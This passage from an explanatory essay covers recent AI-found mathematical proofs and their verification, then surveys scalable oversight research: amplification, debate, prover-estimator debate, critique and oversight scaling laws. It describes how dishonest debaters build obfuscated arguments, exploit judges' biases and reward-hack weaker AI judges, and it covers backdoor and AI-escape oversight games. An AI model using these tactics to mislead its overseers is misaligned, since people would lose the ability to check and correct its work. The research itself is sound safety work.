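People could trust this result because experts could read it. Daniel Litt, whom OpenAI asked to check the proof, soon convinced himself that it was correct. Victor Wang notes that the final version takes only a few pages for someone with a graduate course or two in algebraic number theory, and that a longer one might have put checkers off. Some AI proofs take longer to check. Live Science's *'This is what happened with Claude and me'* reports that mathematicians were still trying to establish whether a proof about the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow was correct almost a month after OpenAI released it. Around 10,000 AI agents had worked on that proof.

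### The Jacobian counterexample

The Jacobian conjecture is about maps whose outputs are polynomials in their inputs. If a quantity called the Jacobian determinant is a nonzero constant, such a map can be undone near every point. The conjecture was that a single inverse then undoes it everywhere. In July 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced a counterexample in three dimensions that he had found with the company's model Claude Fable 5. It sends (*x*, *y*, *z*) to the point with coordinates

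- (1 + *xy*)³*z* + *y*²(1 + *xy*)(4 + 3*xy*)
- *y* + 3*x*(1 + *xy*)²*z* + 3*xy*²(4 + 3*xy*)
- 2*x* − 3*x*²*y* − *x*³*z*

The determinant is −2 everywhere, but the map has no inverse because it sends both (0, 0, −1/4) and (1, −3/2, 13/2) to (−1/4, 0, 0). For the first point this is immediate. For the second, 1 + *xy* and 4 + 3*xy* are both −1/2, so the output coordinates are −13/16 + 9/16 = −1/4, −3/2 + 39/8 − 27/8 = 0, and 2 + 9/2 − 13/2 = 0.

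The mathematician Terence Tao, in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (2026), calls this an extremely quick verification but thinks brute force would have been highly unlikely to find the map. For a general map of this degree, 1,329 coefficients of the determinant must be zero (the post has 1,299, apparently a slip), while the map's three polynomials have only 360 adjustable coefficients in total.

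An explanation of the counterexample came after its discovery. Multiplying a linear polynomial by a quadratic one gives a cubic. A typical cubic has three linear factors, so it splits into a linear and a quadratic part in three ways, and the original pair can't be recovered from the cubic alone. Near any one of these splits, however, a small change can't swap the factors, so the multiplication can be undone locally. Tao derives the counterexample from this idea, but one coincidence that makes it work still lacks a geometric explanation that satisfies him.

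Nobody needed this explanation to accept the result. A verifier that judged only the finished map could have checked it with some algebra, without assessing the strategy. One that scored each step of the search might have rejected steps whose purpose became clear only later.

A learned verifier might also reject a correct result because its knowledge is out of date. In *Locally everywhere does not imply everywhere*, Cook (2026) asked Claude what most mathematicians had believed before the counterexample, and Claude replied that no counterexample had been found. Cook's question didn't include the map, so it didn't test Claude's judgement. But a verifier with the same outdated knowledge could start by assuming that any proof of the new result contains a mistake.

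### Checking steps by fixed rules

Lean is a programming language in which people and AI models can write proofs for a computer to check. Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* explains that a small piece of code called the kernel checks these proofs by applying basic logical rules. If earlier lines have established A and "A implies B", the kernel accepts B, but it doesn't accept A on the basis of B and "A implies B". The kernel isn't trained on examples, so it checks a line the same way whether a student or a future AI model wrote it, and whether or not anyone has used the strategy before. Premise 3 concerns learned verifiers, so it doesn't apply to the kernel.

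The infinite-sum mistake from earlier shows how this works on an error that a learned verifier may not have been trained on. One theorem permits swapping the order of two infinite sums if the absolute values of all the terms have a finite total. Using it in Lean requires a proof of this condition. In the table of 1s and −1s, the absolute values add up to infinity, so no such proof exists and the kernel rejects the step. Juneja and colleagues' APRM repeatedly missed errors of this type.

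The drawback is that a proof must include every detail. The kernel rejects "the remaining cases are similar" even when this is true, so a valid new strategy passes only after someone has written it out in full. Most of the difficulty is then in translating the reasoning into formal language rather than judging it, and AI models now do much of that translation.

### The Riemann hypothesis

The Riemann hypothesis, proposed in 1859, predicts where the zeta function equals zero, which determines how evenly the prime numbers are spread. On November 20, 2026, Alpöge released a proof he had found with Claude, written as 17 million lines of Lean without a conventional paper. The proof builds on Mathlib, a shared library of formal mathematics that has nearly two million lines, according to Lean's website.

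The Lean and Mathlib communities certified the proof the next day. According to their statement, quoted in Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), they checked the proof with several independent programs because a kernel, like any software, can have bugs. Two of these programs come with formal proofs that they can't accept an incorrect proof. They also ran the checks on an inert export, in case the original files contained malicious code.

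HeadTopics' *リーマン予想の証明をClaudeと共同で完成、Leanで検証完了* (2026) reports that Andrew Sutherland of MIT ran his own checks of the proof with three programs. One accepted it in about 28 minutes and another in just over three minutes. In the third, five of the 175,187 files hit a computation limit and passed once he raised it. This is the closest the checkers came to a false rejection, and fixing it took more computing time, not more examples.

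On November 25, Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic published two shorter versions, also written with Claude's help. Techno-Science's *Riemann hypothesis* (2026) reports that one, meant to be readable, has about 300,000 lines, and the other, meant to be compact, has about 76,000. Michael Rubinstein of the University of Waterloo checked the compact version and found no errors. The original was more than 200 times as long, so its length is a poor measure of how hard the reasoning is. A model can also rewrite a formal proof this drastically without anyone needing to trust the rewriting, because the kernel checks the new version from the beginning.

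The strategy's novelty is harder to judge. In a letter quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, Alpöge describes the argument as a descendant of Sergei Stepanov's proof of a similar statement in a simpler setting. Stepanov used a form of multiplicity (roughly, the number of times a zero is repeated) that has no obvious counterpart among whole numbers. The new proof imitates this multiplicity with a long chain of transformations called theta lifts, and Claude worked out how long the chain had to be. Rubinstein's account, summarised in Root.cz's *Důkaz Riemannovy hypotézy zkrácen o 99,6 %*, connects the primes with elliptic curves and theta functions.

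Tao said in March that the problem would probably need either a new type of mathematics or a new connection between separate areas, according to Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*. The proof seems to make such a connection. But Alpöge admits that he isn't yet an expert in the parts Claude worked out, and the number theorist James Maynard noted that no human yet fully understands the proof, according to IBTimes Australia's *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Experts trusted this proof before understanding it, whereas they trusted the unit distance proof because they understood it. Any judgement of this proof's novelty is therefore provisional until they understand it.

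### What a proof checker leaves open

Lean checks that a proof establishes the statement at the top of the file, but not that the statement is the one people had in mind. Suppose someone wants to prove that one whole number, *a*, is always at least as large as another, *b*, and writes this as *a* − *b* ≥ 0. In Lean's natural numbers, subtraction stops at zero, so 3 − 5 equals 0 and the statement is true for every *a* and *b*. Lean would accept a proof of it, even though the proof wouldn't show that *a* is at least as large as *b*.

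The Riemann hypothesis proof was well protected against the risk of an unfaithful formal statement. *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (Loeffler and Stoll, 2025) had already described a formal statement of the hypothesis in Mathlib, so neither Alpöge nor Claude had to write one. Sutherland confirmed that the proof was about Mathlib's statement and that it assumed only Lean's three standard axioms. He also tested whether it yielded other statements known to be equivalent to the hypothesis, which might have exposed a faulty definition. A new question from a stronger model would often have no existing formal statement, so someone would have to judge whether the formal version was faithful.

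Extra assumptions need the same care. On November 29, the company Axiom Math announced an extension of the result to further number fields. The formal version takes three results as axioms, and reviewers still had to confirm that these match the published theorems they are meant to represent. If an axiom were false, the kernel would still accept whatever followed from it.

Outside mathematics and parts of computing, a kernel usually has nothing to check. No set of formal rules decides whether the patients in a trial are representative or whether a historical source is reliable. A person or a learned verifier has to judge such steps, and the argument about unfamiliar reasoning fully applies to them. It also applies to informal proofs until they are translated into a formal language, which is why DeepSeekMath-V2 needed a learned verifier.

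### Failures and rediscoveries

Research-level attempts fail far more often than these results suggest. Feng, Trinh and colleagues (2026) used Google's Gemini on 700 of Erdős's conjectures that a database listed as open. An AI system screened the attempts and experts judged what remained. According to *From Solvers to Research* (2026), they counted 13 problems as addressed, but eight of these already had solutions in the literature, which the work had found. The other five, 0.7% of the 700, had solutions that seemed new. The count omits any unusual but valid proof that the screening rejected.

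If only 13 of 700 proofs were correct, a verifier that accepted 5% of the incorrect ones would pass about 34 incorrect proofs, more than twice the number of correct ones.

Some proofs are correct but not new. In January 2026, GPT-5.2 Pro solved several of Erdős's problems, which *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) says are generally regarded as low-hanging fruit. One had already appeared in China's 2012 selection test for the International Mathematical Olympiad, and another could be solved with known methods. Wood points out that the model's unit distance proof did not cite closely related earlier work, which makes it harder to tell how much the model came up with itself.

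Reviewers mostly give familiar reasons for why a proof is wrong. In the First Proof experiments, these included skipping steps, misusing citations and answering an easier question than the one posed.

In the summer of 2026, an unreleased version of Claude tried more than 600 approaches to proving the Riemann hypothesis. None succeeded, although the work produced a partial result on a related problem. Anthropic published an account of the attempt, but most failed attempts leave no public record.

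### Selection and expert surprise

The famous successes can't show how reliable AI reasoning is, because people hear only about the attempts that succeeded. Wood makes this point about the unit distance result and adds that it will often be easier for AI to convince people that it has a proof than to produce a correct one. The three discoveries are also unusually easy to check, even for mathematics. One has a short proof, another needs only a calculation, and the third was written in a language that a kernel can check.

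Expert surprise is also a poor measure of how far a strategy is from what earlier models would write. Timothy Gowers, another of the nine mathematicians, suggests measuring a proof's difficulty roughly by the length, in bits, of the shortest set of hints that would let an expert reconstruct it. Someone without a 20-bit hint could try all 2²⁰ possibilities, or about a million, much as someone collecting training data might sample a weak model a million times. For the unit distance proof, the hints might include looking for a counterexample, generalising the best known construction and using fields of increasing degree. Gowers guesses that the full list is fairly short.

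The first of these hints, to look for a counterexample, is nominally worth one bit, since the only alternative is to look for a proof. Gowers counts it as more because he and most others thought the conjecture was true. For an expert who saw a 2% chance that it was false, the hint would be worth log₂ 50, or about 5.6 bits. But Shankar noticed that the model spent most of its reasoning trying to build a counterexample. If the model was already more likely than not to try that, the hint would have been worth less than one bit. Older models may have had the same tendency. If so, the part of the strategy that most surprised experts would have been easy to sample from them.

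Conversely, experts might call a proof routine because every step uses a standard method, even though no earlier model could have carried out such a long calculation without mistakes. Repeatedly sampling older models on the unit distance problem would give a rough idea of how rare the strategy was for them. Their training data must have ended before May 2026, because newer models may have been trained on the proof.

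## Scalable oversight: supervising reasoning the overseer could not produce

Where no proof checker applies, someone still has to judge a stronger model's work. Scalable oversight tries to use the fact that judging an argument can be easier than producing it. A person who could not have written a proof may still see that one line is wrong, if the line is short and someone points to it.

The main proposals assume that a hard judgement can be divided into easy ones, that a model as strong as the generator can find where the generator's reasoning fails, and that the overseer will recognise the failure once they see it. If all three assumptions hold, training examples from earlier models matter less, because nobody has to judge a new strategy as a whole.

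### Amplification

*Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) proposes iterated amplification. A person splits a hard question into subquestions, gives each to a copy of the current model and combines the answers. The model then learns to produce the combined answers directly. Copies of the improved model can then help the person answer slightly harder questions. To compare two transit system designs, for example, the person might ask some copies to estimate construction costs and others to look for groups of passengers that a design serves badly, then decide how much each consideration matters.

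The key assumption is that a person coordinating several copies does better than one copy alone. A small advantage is enough, because training can build on it many times.

Christiano and colleagues tested amplification on five toy tasks. In one, the model sees a rule that sends each of 64 items to another item, and has to work out where an item ends up after many applications of the rule. Applying the rule 40 times is the same as applying it 20 times and then 20 times more, so the question splits easily. A hand-written program did the splitting in place of a person. Amplification solved all five tasks and was at most modestly slower than training on correct answers. It needed between 6,000 and 24,000 calls to the program, whereas ordinary training needed tens of millions of correct answers. The researchers acknowledge that these tasks don't show whether people can divide up real problems.

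In amplification, copies of the current model supply new answers throughout training, so the method doesn't need a stock of old solutions. It does need examples of how people split questions and combine answers. To save human time, the researchers train a second model to imitate those people, and they have to keep updating it because the subanswers change as the copies improve. The imitator therefore has much the same problem as a PRM trained on an earlier generator.

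Mistakes can also build up. Suppose that each question needs three subanswers, that one wrong subanswer spoils the result, and that the simplest answers are right 98% of the time. Answers one level up are then right 94% of the time, and answers three levels up are right 58% of the time.

Amplification also supervises reasoning less than it may seem to. The trained model learns the answers but not necessarily the method, and Christiano and colleagues expect that it may solve problems quite differently from how the person divided them. A developer would still need another way to check the steps the model takes.

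Step-by-step verification relies on a similar assumption about division. If a stronger model compresses several inferences into one line, a verifier can ask for the missing lines until each is simple enough to check, provided those lines exist. *Debate update* (Barnes and Christiano, 2020) pointed out that experts can justifiably be 90% confident of many things without being able to write down, in a reasonable time, an argument that a layperson could check. Their confidence may come from long experience instead of a chain of inferences. A stronger model might rely on the same kind of experience, learned from far more data.

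### Debate

In *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018), two models give answers to a question and then take turns making short statements. A human judge picks the model that gave the most true and useful information. The game is zero-sum, so each model has a reason to expose the other's mistakes. The proposal depends on the claim that it is harder to lie than to refute a lie.

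A short debate can settle a question whose full solution is very long. Suppose Alice claims that there are 169 prime numbers up to 1,000, when there are 168. She has to say how many lie in each half, and answers 95 up to 500 and 74 above it. Her opponent, Bob, knows the second figure is wrong and challenges it, so Alice has to split that range too. After about ten rounds they disagree about a single number, perhaps 901. The judge only has to check Alice's additions and see that 901 is 17 × 53.

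Irving and colleagues express this power in terms of complexity theory. A judge who can do only quick calculations can settle any problem in PSPACE if the debaters are ideal. PSPACE is the class of problems a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory, however long it takes. Without an opponent in the debate, the same judge can settle only problems whose answers come with a short, checkable proof.

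Debate matters to the argument about old training data mainly because the same model can play both sides. The critic then improves whenever the generator does, and nobody has to predict the new model's mistakes. In the infinite-sum example, a critic could point out that each row adds up to 0, so the row totals can't add up to 1. A verifier that had never seen anyone wrongly swap two infinite sums could confirm this by adding up the rows. Debate can also protect a valid new strategy. If a verifier doubts the short argument about the knockout tournament, the generator can defend the one claim in question, that each match removes exactly one player.

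When one model argues both sides of a debate, both sides share its misconceptions, so neither will object to a wrong step that the model cannot detect. Jin and colleagues found that models accept their own errors more readily than other models' errors, which makes this a serious concern, although those models were not competing to win a debate.

The 2018 paper's only formal experiment used pictures of handwritten digits. Two players saw the whole picture and argued for different digits by revealing pixels, while the judge saw only those pixels. The judge was a small network trained to recognise digits from randomly chosen pixels. Its accuracy was 59.4% with six random pixels and 88.9% with six pixels chosen in a debate. With four pixels, accuracy rose from 48.2% to 85.2%. The gains were much smaller if the dishonest player didn't have to commit to a particular wrong digit at the start.

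This result is mildly encouraging about unfamiliar inputs, since the players' deliberately chosen pixels were unlike the random ones in the judge's training data. But the pictures were still ordinary digits, and the players couldn't lie about a pixel's colour.

### Obfuscated arguments

Alice lost the debate about prime numbers because Bob knew which half of her count was wrong. An honest debater often doesn't know where the error is. Barnes and Christiano ran debates on physics questions with human debaters and judges, and found that the dishonest side could often build an "obfuscated argument", which has a fatal error that neither side can locate.

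A version of their example uses a number that is the product of two enormous primes. Both debaters can quickly show that the number isn't prime, but finding its factors would take far too long. Alice still claims it is prime. If she were wrong, it would have a factor no larger than its square root, so she divides the numbers up to the square root into four ranges and claims that none of them contains a factor. Exactly one of her four claims is false. Bob knows this but can't tell which one, because knowing would bring him closer to factoring the number. If he guesses, Alice divides the range he picks into four again, and after a few rounds he is almost certainly challenging a true claim.

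Barnes and Christiano don't think this particular case would defeat debate, because Bob might persuade the judge that errors in Alice's argument are unusually hard to find. They worry more about ordinary questions, because they could apparently construct an obfuscated argument that looked like an honest one for every physics question they were studying. To do this, they repeatedly pick a supporting claim that is probably true if the answer is right and about 50% likely to be true if it is wrong. If the answer is wrong, the chance that ten independent claims of this kind are all true is only about one in a thousand. The dishonest debater can then build on the false claims without knowing which they are.

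The judge can't reject every long argument in which the critic finds no mistake, because honest arguments can be long too. Spot-checking doesn't help much either. If an argument has 1,000 steps and one is wrong, checking 100 of them at random misses the error 90% of the time. Barnes and Christiano conclude that we can trust an argument only if it is small enough for random checks to find a flaw, or robust enough that it would take many flaws to make its conclusion false.

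More recent training data would not solve this problem. Even a judge that made no errors on small claims from the strongest model available would see one correct step after another. The difficulty is finding the bad step, and a strong critic doesn't help if the generator can produce flaws that neither can find.

### Prover-estimator debate

One way to avoid obfuscation is to have the debaters write out the whole argument in a form people can check. Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023), in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, prove that an honest debater can then win with moderate computation, even against a dishonest one that uses exponentially more. But as *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* explains, the human-checkable argument may be far too long to write out, even when the model's own reasoning is short.

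*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) instead lets the critic be uncertain. The prover, Alice, divides her claim into subclaims. The estimator, Bob, states how likely each combination of true and false subclaims is, without having to find the false one. Alice then chooses a subclaim and states whether Bob's probability for it is too low or too high. They repeat this process on the chosen subclaim until they reach something a person can judge. Alice gains when Bob's probabilities are wrong in the direction she named and loses when they are wrong in the other.

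In the example with four ranges, Bob can say that exactly one claim is false and that each is equally likely to be the false one. He is then giving each claim a 75% chance of being true and the number no chance of being prime. Alice can pick a claim and say that 75% is too low. In a simplified version of the game, she gains 0.25 if the claim is true and loses 0.75 if it is false. If she knows no more than Bob about where the factor is, the claim is true three times out of four, so on average she gains nothing. Her obfuscation no longer helps her, because Bob can admit that he doesn't know which claim is false without conceding the argument.

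This also makes winning harder for honest provers, because Bob can express doubt about a correct argument too. An honest Alice is therefore guaranteed to win only if she can answer every subclaim and her argument is stable. An argument is ρ-stable if its conclusion has at most a probability ρε of being wrong whenever each subclaim has at most a probability ε of being wrong.

Suppose a conclusion rests on four subclaims and fails if any one of them is false. If exactly one is false, and all four are equally likely to be the false one, each has a 25% chance of being wrong while the conclusion is certain to be wrong, so ρ is 4. If the conclusion instead fails only when at least two subclaims are false, ρ is 2. The number of debates needed for a useful training signal grows roughly as ρ raised to the number of levels. With five levels, there are 4⁵, or 1,024, claims at the bottom, and the fragile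 argument needs about 1,024 debates while the robust one needs about 32.

A mathematical proof is fragile because a single false step invalidates it. The theorem therefore offers little advantage over checking every step of the step-by-step reasoning that most PRMs judge. It offers more for conclusions that rest on many partly independent pieces of evidence, such as the conclusion that most studies of a drug support its use. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest that debaters could prove mathematical subclaims in Lean and use this kind of debate for the rest.

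When a correct argument has no stable version that Alice can find, the protocol rejects it. This false rejection is safer than a false acceptance, but it could still exclude a valid new strategy whose steps all depend on one another.

The guarantee against a dishonest Alice doesn't require stability. For any fixed strategy she uses, some Bob can hold down her average reward with a limited amount of extra computation. The bound on that computation contains a factor of 2³ᵠ, where *q* is the number of subclaims at each level. This factor is 4,096 for four subclaims and about a billion for ten. More importantly, the theorem doesn't show how to find this Bob. The proof constructs him with a procedure that needs the correct answers at every stage, and according to the paper, nobody could run it. Whether ordinary training would produce a similar estimator is an open question. The July 2026 version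 of the paper corrects an error in the main theorem's original definition of stability.

### Critique

A critic can help a judge without a full debate. In 2022, Saunders and colleagues at OpenAI trained models to write critiques of summaries, and the critiques helped people find flaws. Larger models wrote summaries that were harder to criticise, but they were also better critics. The researchers also compared how well models could tell that an answer was flawed with how well they could explain the flaw, and found signs that even large models had relevant knowledge that didn't appear in their critiques.

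This gap matters because a human judge can check a model's verdict only if the model states the flaw it found. Suppose a model correctly labels 90 of 100 wrong solutions as wrong, but can support only 60 of those labels with an objection that the judge can confirm. For the other 30, supervision depends on the model's reliability, which is what the judge was trying to establish.

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) tested when a critique helps a weaker judge. A strong model wrote a solution and argued for it. A second copy of the model, the critic, decided whether it agreed and explained why. A weaker model then judged whether the solution was correct. The comparison condition, called consultancy, had no critic. The tasks were 976 programming problems and 120 visual puzzles from ARC-AGI-2, which require inferring a rule from a few examples.

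The table shows how many problems each model solved alone and how many percentage points the critic added to the judge's macro-F1, the average of its F1 scores on correct and incorrect solutions.

| Strong model | Judge | Task | Strong model solves | Judge solves | Gain from critic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | Code | 73.7% | 65.2% | +14.0 |
| Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | Code | 65.2% | 52.0% | −0.2 |
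| gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | Code | 67.7% | 59.0% | +1.4 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | Puzzles | 62.5% | 12.5% | +14.0 |
| Opus 4.6 | Opus 4.5 | Puzzles | 60.5% | 28.8% | +15.7 |

With a simpler prompt, the first gain fell to 7.3 points. In the three pairs where the critic helped, the rate at which judges accepted wrong solutions fell by 7 to 10 percentage points, and they rejected correct ones about as often as before.

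Critics helped when they classified solutions better than the judge could alone and the judge checked what they wrote. In the two pairs without a real gain, neither condition held. Researchers reviewed a sample of gpt-oss-20B's correct verdicts and found that it did its own checking in 82% of them under consultancy but only 31% in debates, where it tended to summarise the critic's opinion instead. The gap in solving ability didn't determine whether the critic helped. Gemini 3 Flash solved only one puzzle in eight, yet it could make good use of a stronger critic, perhaps because it could test an objection against the examples in the puzzle.

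Further rounds of argument made no measurable difference, so one independent critique provided nearly all of the benefit. Even with only five pairs, this is useful evidence that an overseer can reject reasoning it couldn't have produced. But when the critics were wrong, they had mostly approved wrong solutions, so a critic can't be relied on to find the errors it shares with the generator.

### Experiments with people and weaker models

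To test an oversight method, researchers need to know the right answers. A design called sandwiching uses a task at which the model is better than the non-experts supervising it, but where experts can still score the result. Bowman and colleagues tried a simple version in 2022, in which people who answered difficult multiple-choice questions with the help of an unreliable chatbot did better than either the chatbot or unassisted people. If a future model is better than the experts too, there may be nobody who can score the result.

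Debate experiments have given more mixed results. In several of the early successes, the debaters had a text that the judge couldn't see, so debate may have helped by bringing out its facts. In 2024, Kenton and colleagues also used tasks in mathematics, code and logic where nothing was hidden. Elasky and colleagues report that debate's advantage over consultancy was smaller on these tasks. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) adds that debate didn't consistently beat having the judge answer the question directly.

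Consultancy can also be an easy baseline to beat. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) notes that the lower accuracy under consultancy comes from experiments in which the consultant had to defend the wrong answer half the time. Elasky and colleagues avoided this by letting the strong model argue for its own answer.

Carro and colleagues measured judges' beliefs before and after a debate. Claude Opus 4.5 argued both sides of questions about little-known technologies, such as whether supersonic airliners had ever been in commercial service. By design, about half of the judges started with a false belief about the general topic. Debate raised human judges' accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%. Listening to a single consultant did not change accuracy significantly (51.3% before, 48.8% after).

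That is a real improvement, but 57.6% is not far above the 50% expected from guessing between two answers. The paper also reports that the benefit carried over to related questions, where accuracy rose from 50.6% to 58.4%, but with a *p*-value of 1.0, this rise could easily be chance. Combining several people's weighted votes did better, raising accuracy from 45.8% to 65.3%.

AI judges gained less from debate. Without any prompting about prior beliefs, debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.9% to 90.4%, but Claude Sonnet 4's went from 85.3% to 79.0%, a drop that was not quite statistically significant. Larger groups of AI judges didn't help significantly.

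Adversarial argument may be hard for the weakest judges to follow. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026) had two models work through their disagreement together instead of trying to defeat each other. For one pair of models, this beat debate by 6.3% with the weakest judges but did 3.7% and 2.8% worse than debate with stronger judges. A joint answer has a disadvantage, though, if both models are mistaken or want to mislead the judge.

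### Oversight as the gap grows

Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, tried to measure how the chance of successful oversight depends on the gap in ability. They had many models play four games, each with an overseer and an opponent trying to defeat it:

- **Mafia.** Five villagers try to identify one hidden enemy.
- **Debate.** A judge tries to pick the correct side.
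- **Backdoor Code.** An inspector looks for a hidden malicious change to a program.
- **Wargames.** A monitor tries to stop a fictional AI system from escaping.

They gave each model an Elo score in both roles, as in chess. An overseer with score *G* beats an opponent with score *H* with probability

1 / (1 + 10^((*H* − *G*)/400)).

An overseer with an equal score has a 50% chance, and one 400 points behind has about 9%. The researchers fitted lines relating these scores to the models' general ability, measured by their ratings on Chatbot Arena, where people vote for the better of two responses.

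Against an opponent 400 points above the overseer in general ability, the estimated success rates were 51.7% for Debate, 13.5% for Mafia, 10.0% for Backdoor Code and 9.4% for Wargames. Debate's lead is misleading because a judge who guesses at random picks the right side half the time, whereas random play almost never wins the other games. Debate's 51.7% is therefore barely better than no oversight.

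The trends in the debate game are more encouraging than the success rate. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, stronger judges did better, while stronger debaters were no more successful at defeating them. In Backdoor Code, opponents gained more from being stronger than inspectors did, but this was because stronger opponents more often wrote backdoors that worked. Their working backdoors were no more likely to escape detection than those of weaker models. This differs from Zhou and colleagues' finding that stronger generators' mistakes are harder to detect, perhaps because a deliberate backdoor is a different kind of flaw from an honest mistake.

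Developers might not need to cross a large gap at once. In nested oversight, a trusted model oversees a slightly stronger one, which then oversees the next. Every step has to succeed, so the probabilities multiply. Suppose the final model is 800 points above the first overseer in general ability, and overseers have a 400-point advantage in the game over opponents of equal ability. With a single step, the overseer is 400 points behind in the game and succeeds 9% of the time. With two equal steps, each overseer is level with its opponent, and both succeed 25% of the time. Four steps raise the chance that every step succeeds to 33%, but eight lower it to 27% because there are more chances to fail. If overseers have no such advantage, a single step is best.

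Like the results on coverage, this favours retraining or relabelling with each new model, at least when checking is easier than deceiving. But the multi-step figures are calculated from the fitted lines, and the study never used one model to align the next. A mistake left uncorrected at one step could make the next overseer worse.

### What the judge still has to recognise

These methods all end with a judge, which is the strongest reason to doubt that they avoid depending on old training data. Irving and colleagues expected that having people judge every debate would be too expensive, so they proposed training a model on human verdicts to judge most of them. They thought this would take relatively little data, because judging a debate should be easier than taking part in one. But the resulting model is a learned verifier whose training examples come from past debates.

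The judge's task is at least easier than a PRM's. It has to decide whether 901 is prime or a row adds up to 0, rather than whether a whole unfamiliar strategy works. Claims like these are more likely to resemble its training examples, so an older judge could remain useful for longer.

A dishonest generator can choose claims that the judge is likely to accept wrongly. Suppose a judge wrongly accepts 1% of false small claims, and a generator has 200 different false claims that would each support the same wrong conclusion. If the judge's errors are independent, there is an 87% chance that it would accept at least one of them. A generator that learns through training which false claims the judge accepts can use one every time. A critic can object, but the objection fails if the judge doesn't understand it. The proof for prover-estimator debate also assumes that the human judgement in the last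 round is correct.

Debaters can also exploit the weaknesses of human judges. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) had 369 people each judge one AI-written debate about who was guilty in a detective story. The researchers rewrote one side's arguments to use jargon, extra length, logical fallacies or repeated emphasis on facts from the opening. Although the evidence in the stories stayed the same, the changes moved verdicts towards the rewritten side by an average of 8.6 percentage points, and they helped that side whether it was right or wrong about who was guilty. The average probably overstates the effect of rhetoric in general, because the researchers kept only rewritten debates that had changed at least one AI judge's verdict.

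Models trained through debate may discover such tricks for themselves. Carro and colleagues cite a 2026 study in which training with a weaker AI judge improved mathematical reasoning, but the debaters also learned to exploit the judge. However, they describe *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026) as the first evidence that debate training reduces exploitation of the reward, compared with ordinary training on an AI judge's feedback. In that study's debates, one model solves a problem, another criticises the solution and the first replies.

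*An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) says what evidence developers would need before relying on debate for an AI system that does research inside an AI company. They would have to show that the system has become good at debate, that being good at debate makes it mostly honest, that it won't become much less honest in use, and that its work can tolerate some errors. To keep the system honest, developers would continue training it while it is in use. Debate would therefore still need fresh judgements, though on smaller questions than a PRM has to answer.

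Elasky and colleagues recommend testing two things before using a critic: whether it classifies solutions better than the judge does alone, and whether the judge really checks the critic's objections. Developers could easily repeat both tests with each new model. The first test requires solutions whose correctness is already known, so for problems that only the new model can solve, developers would have to assume that the critic's advantage carries over.
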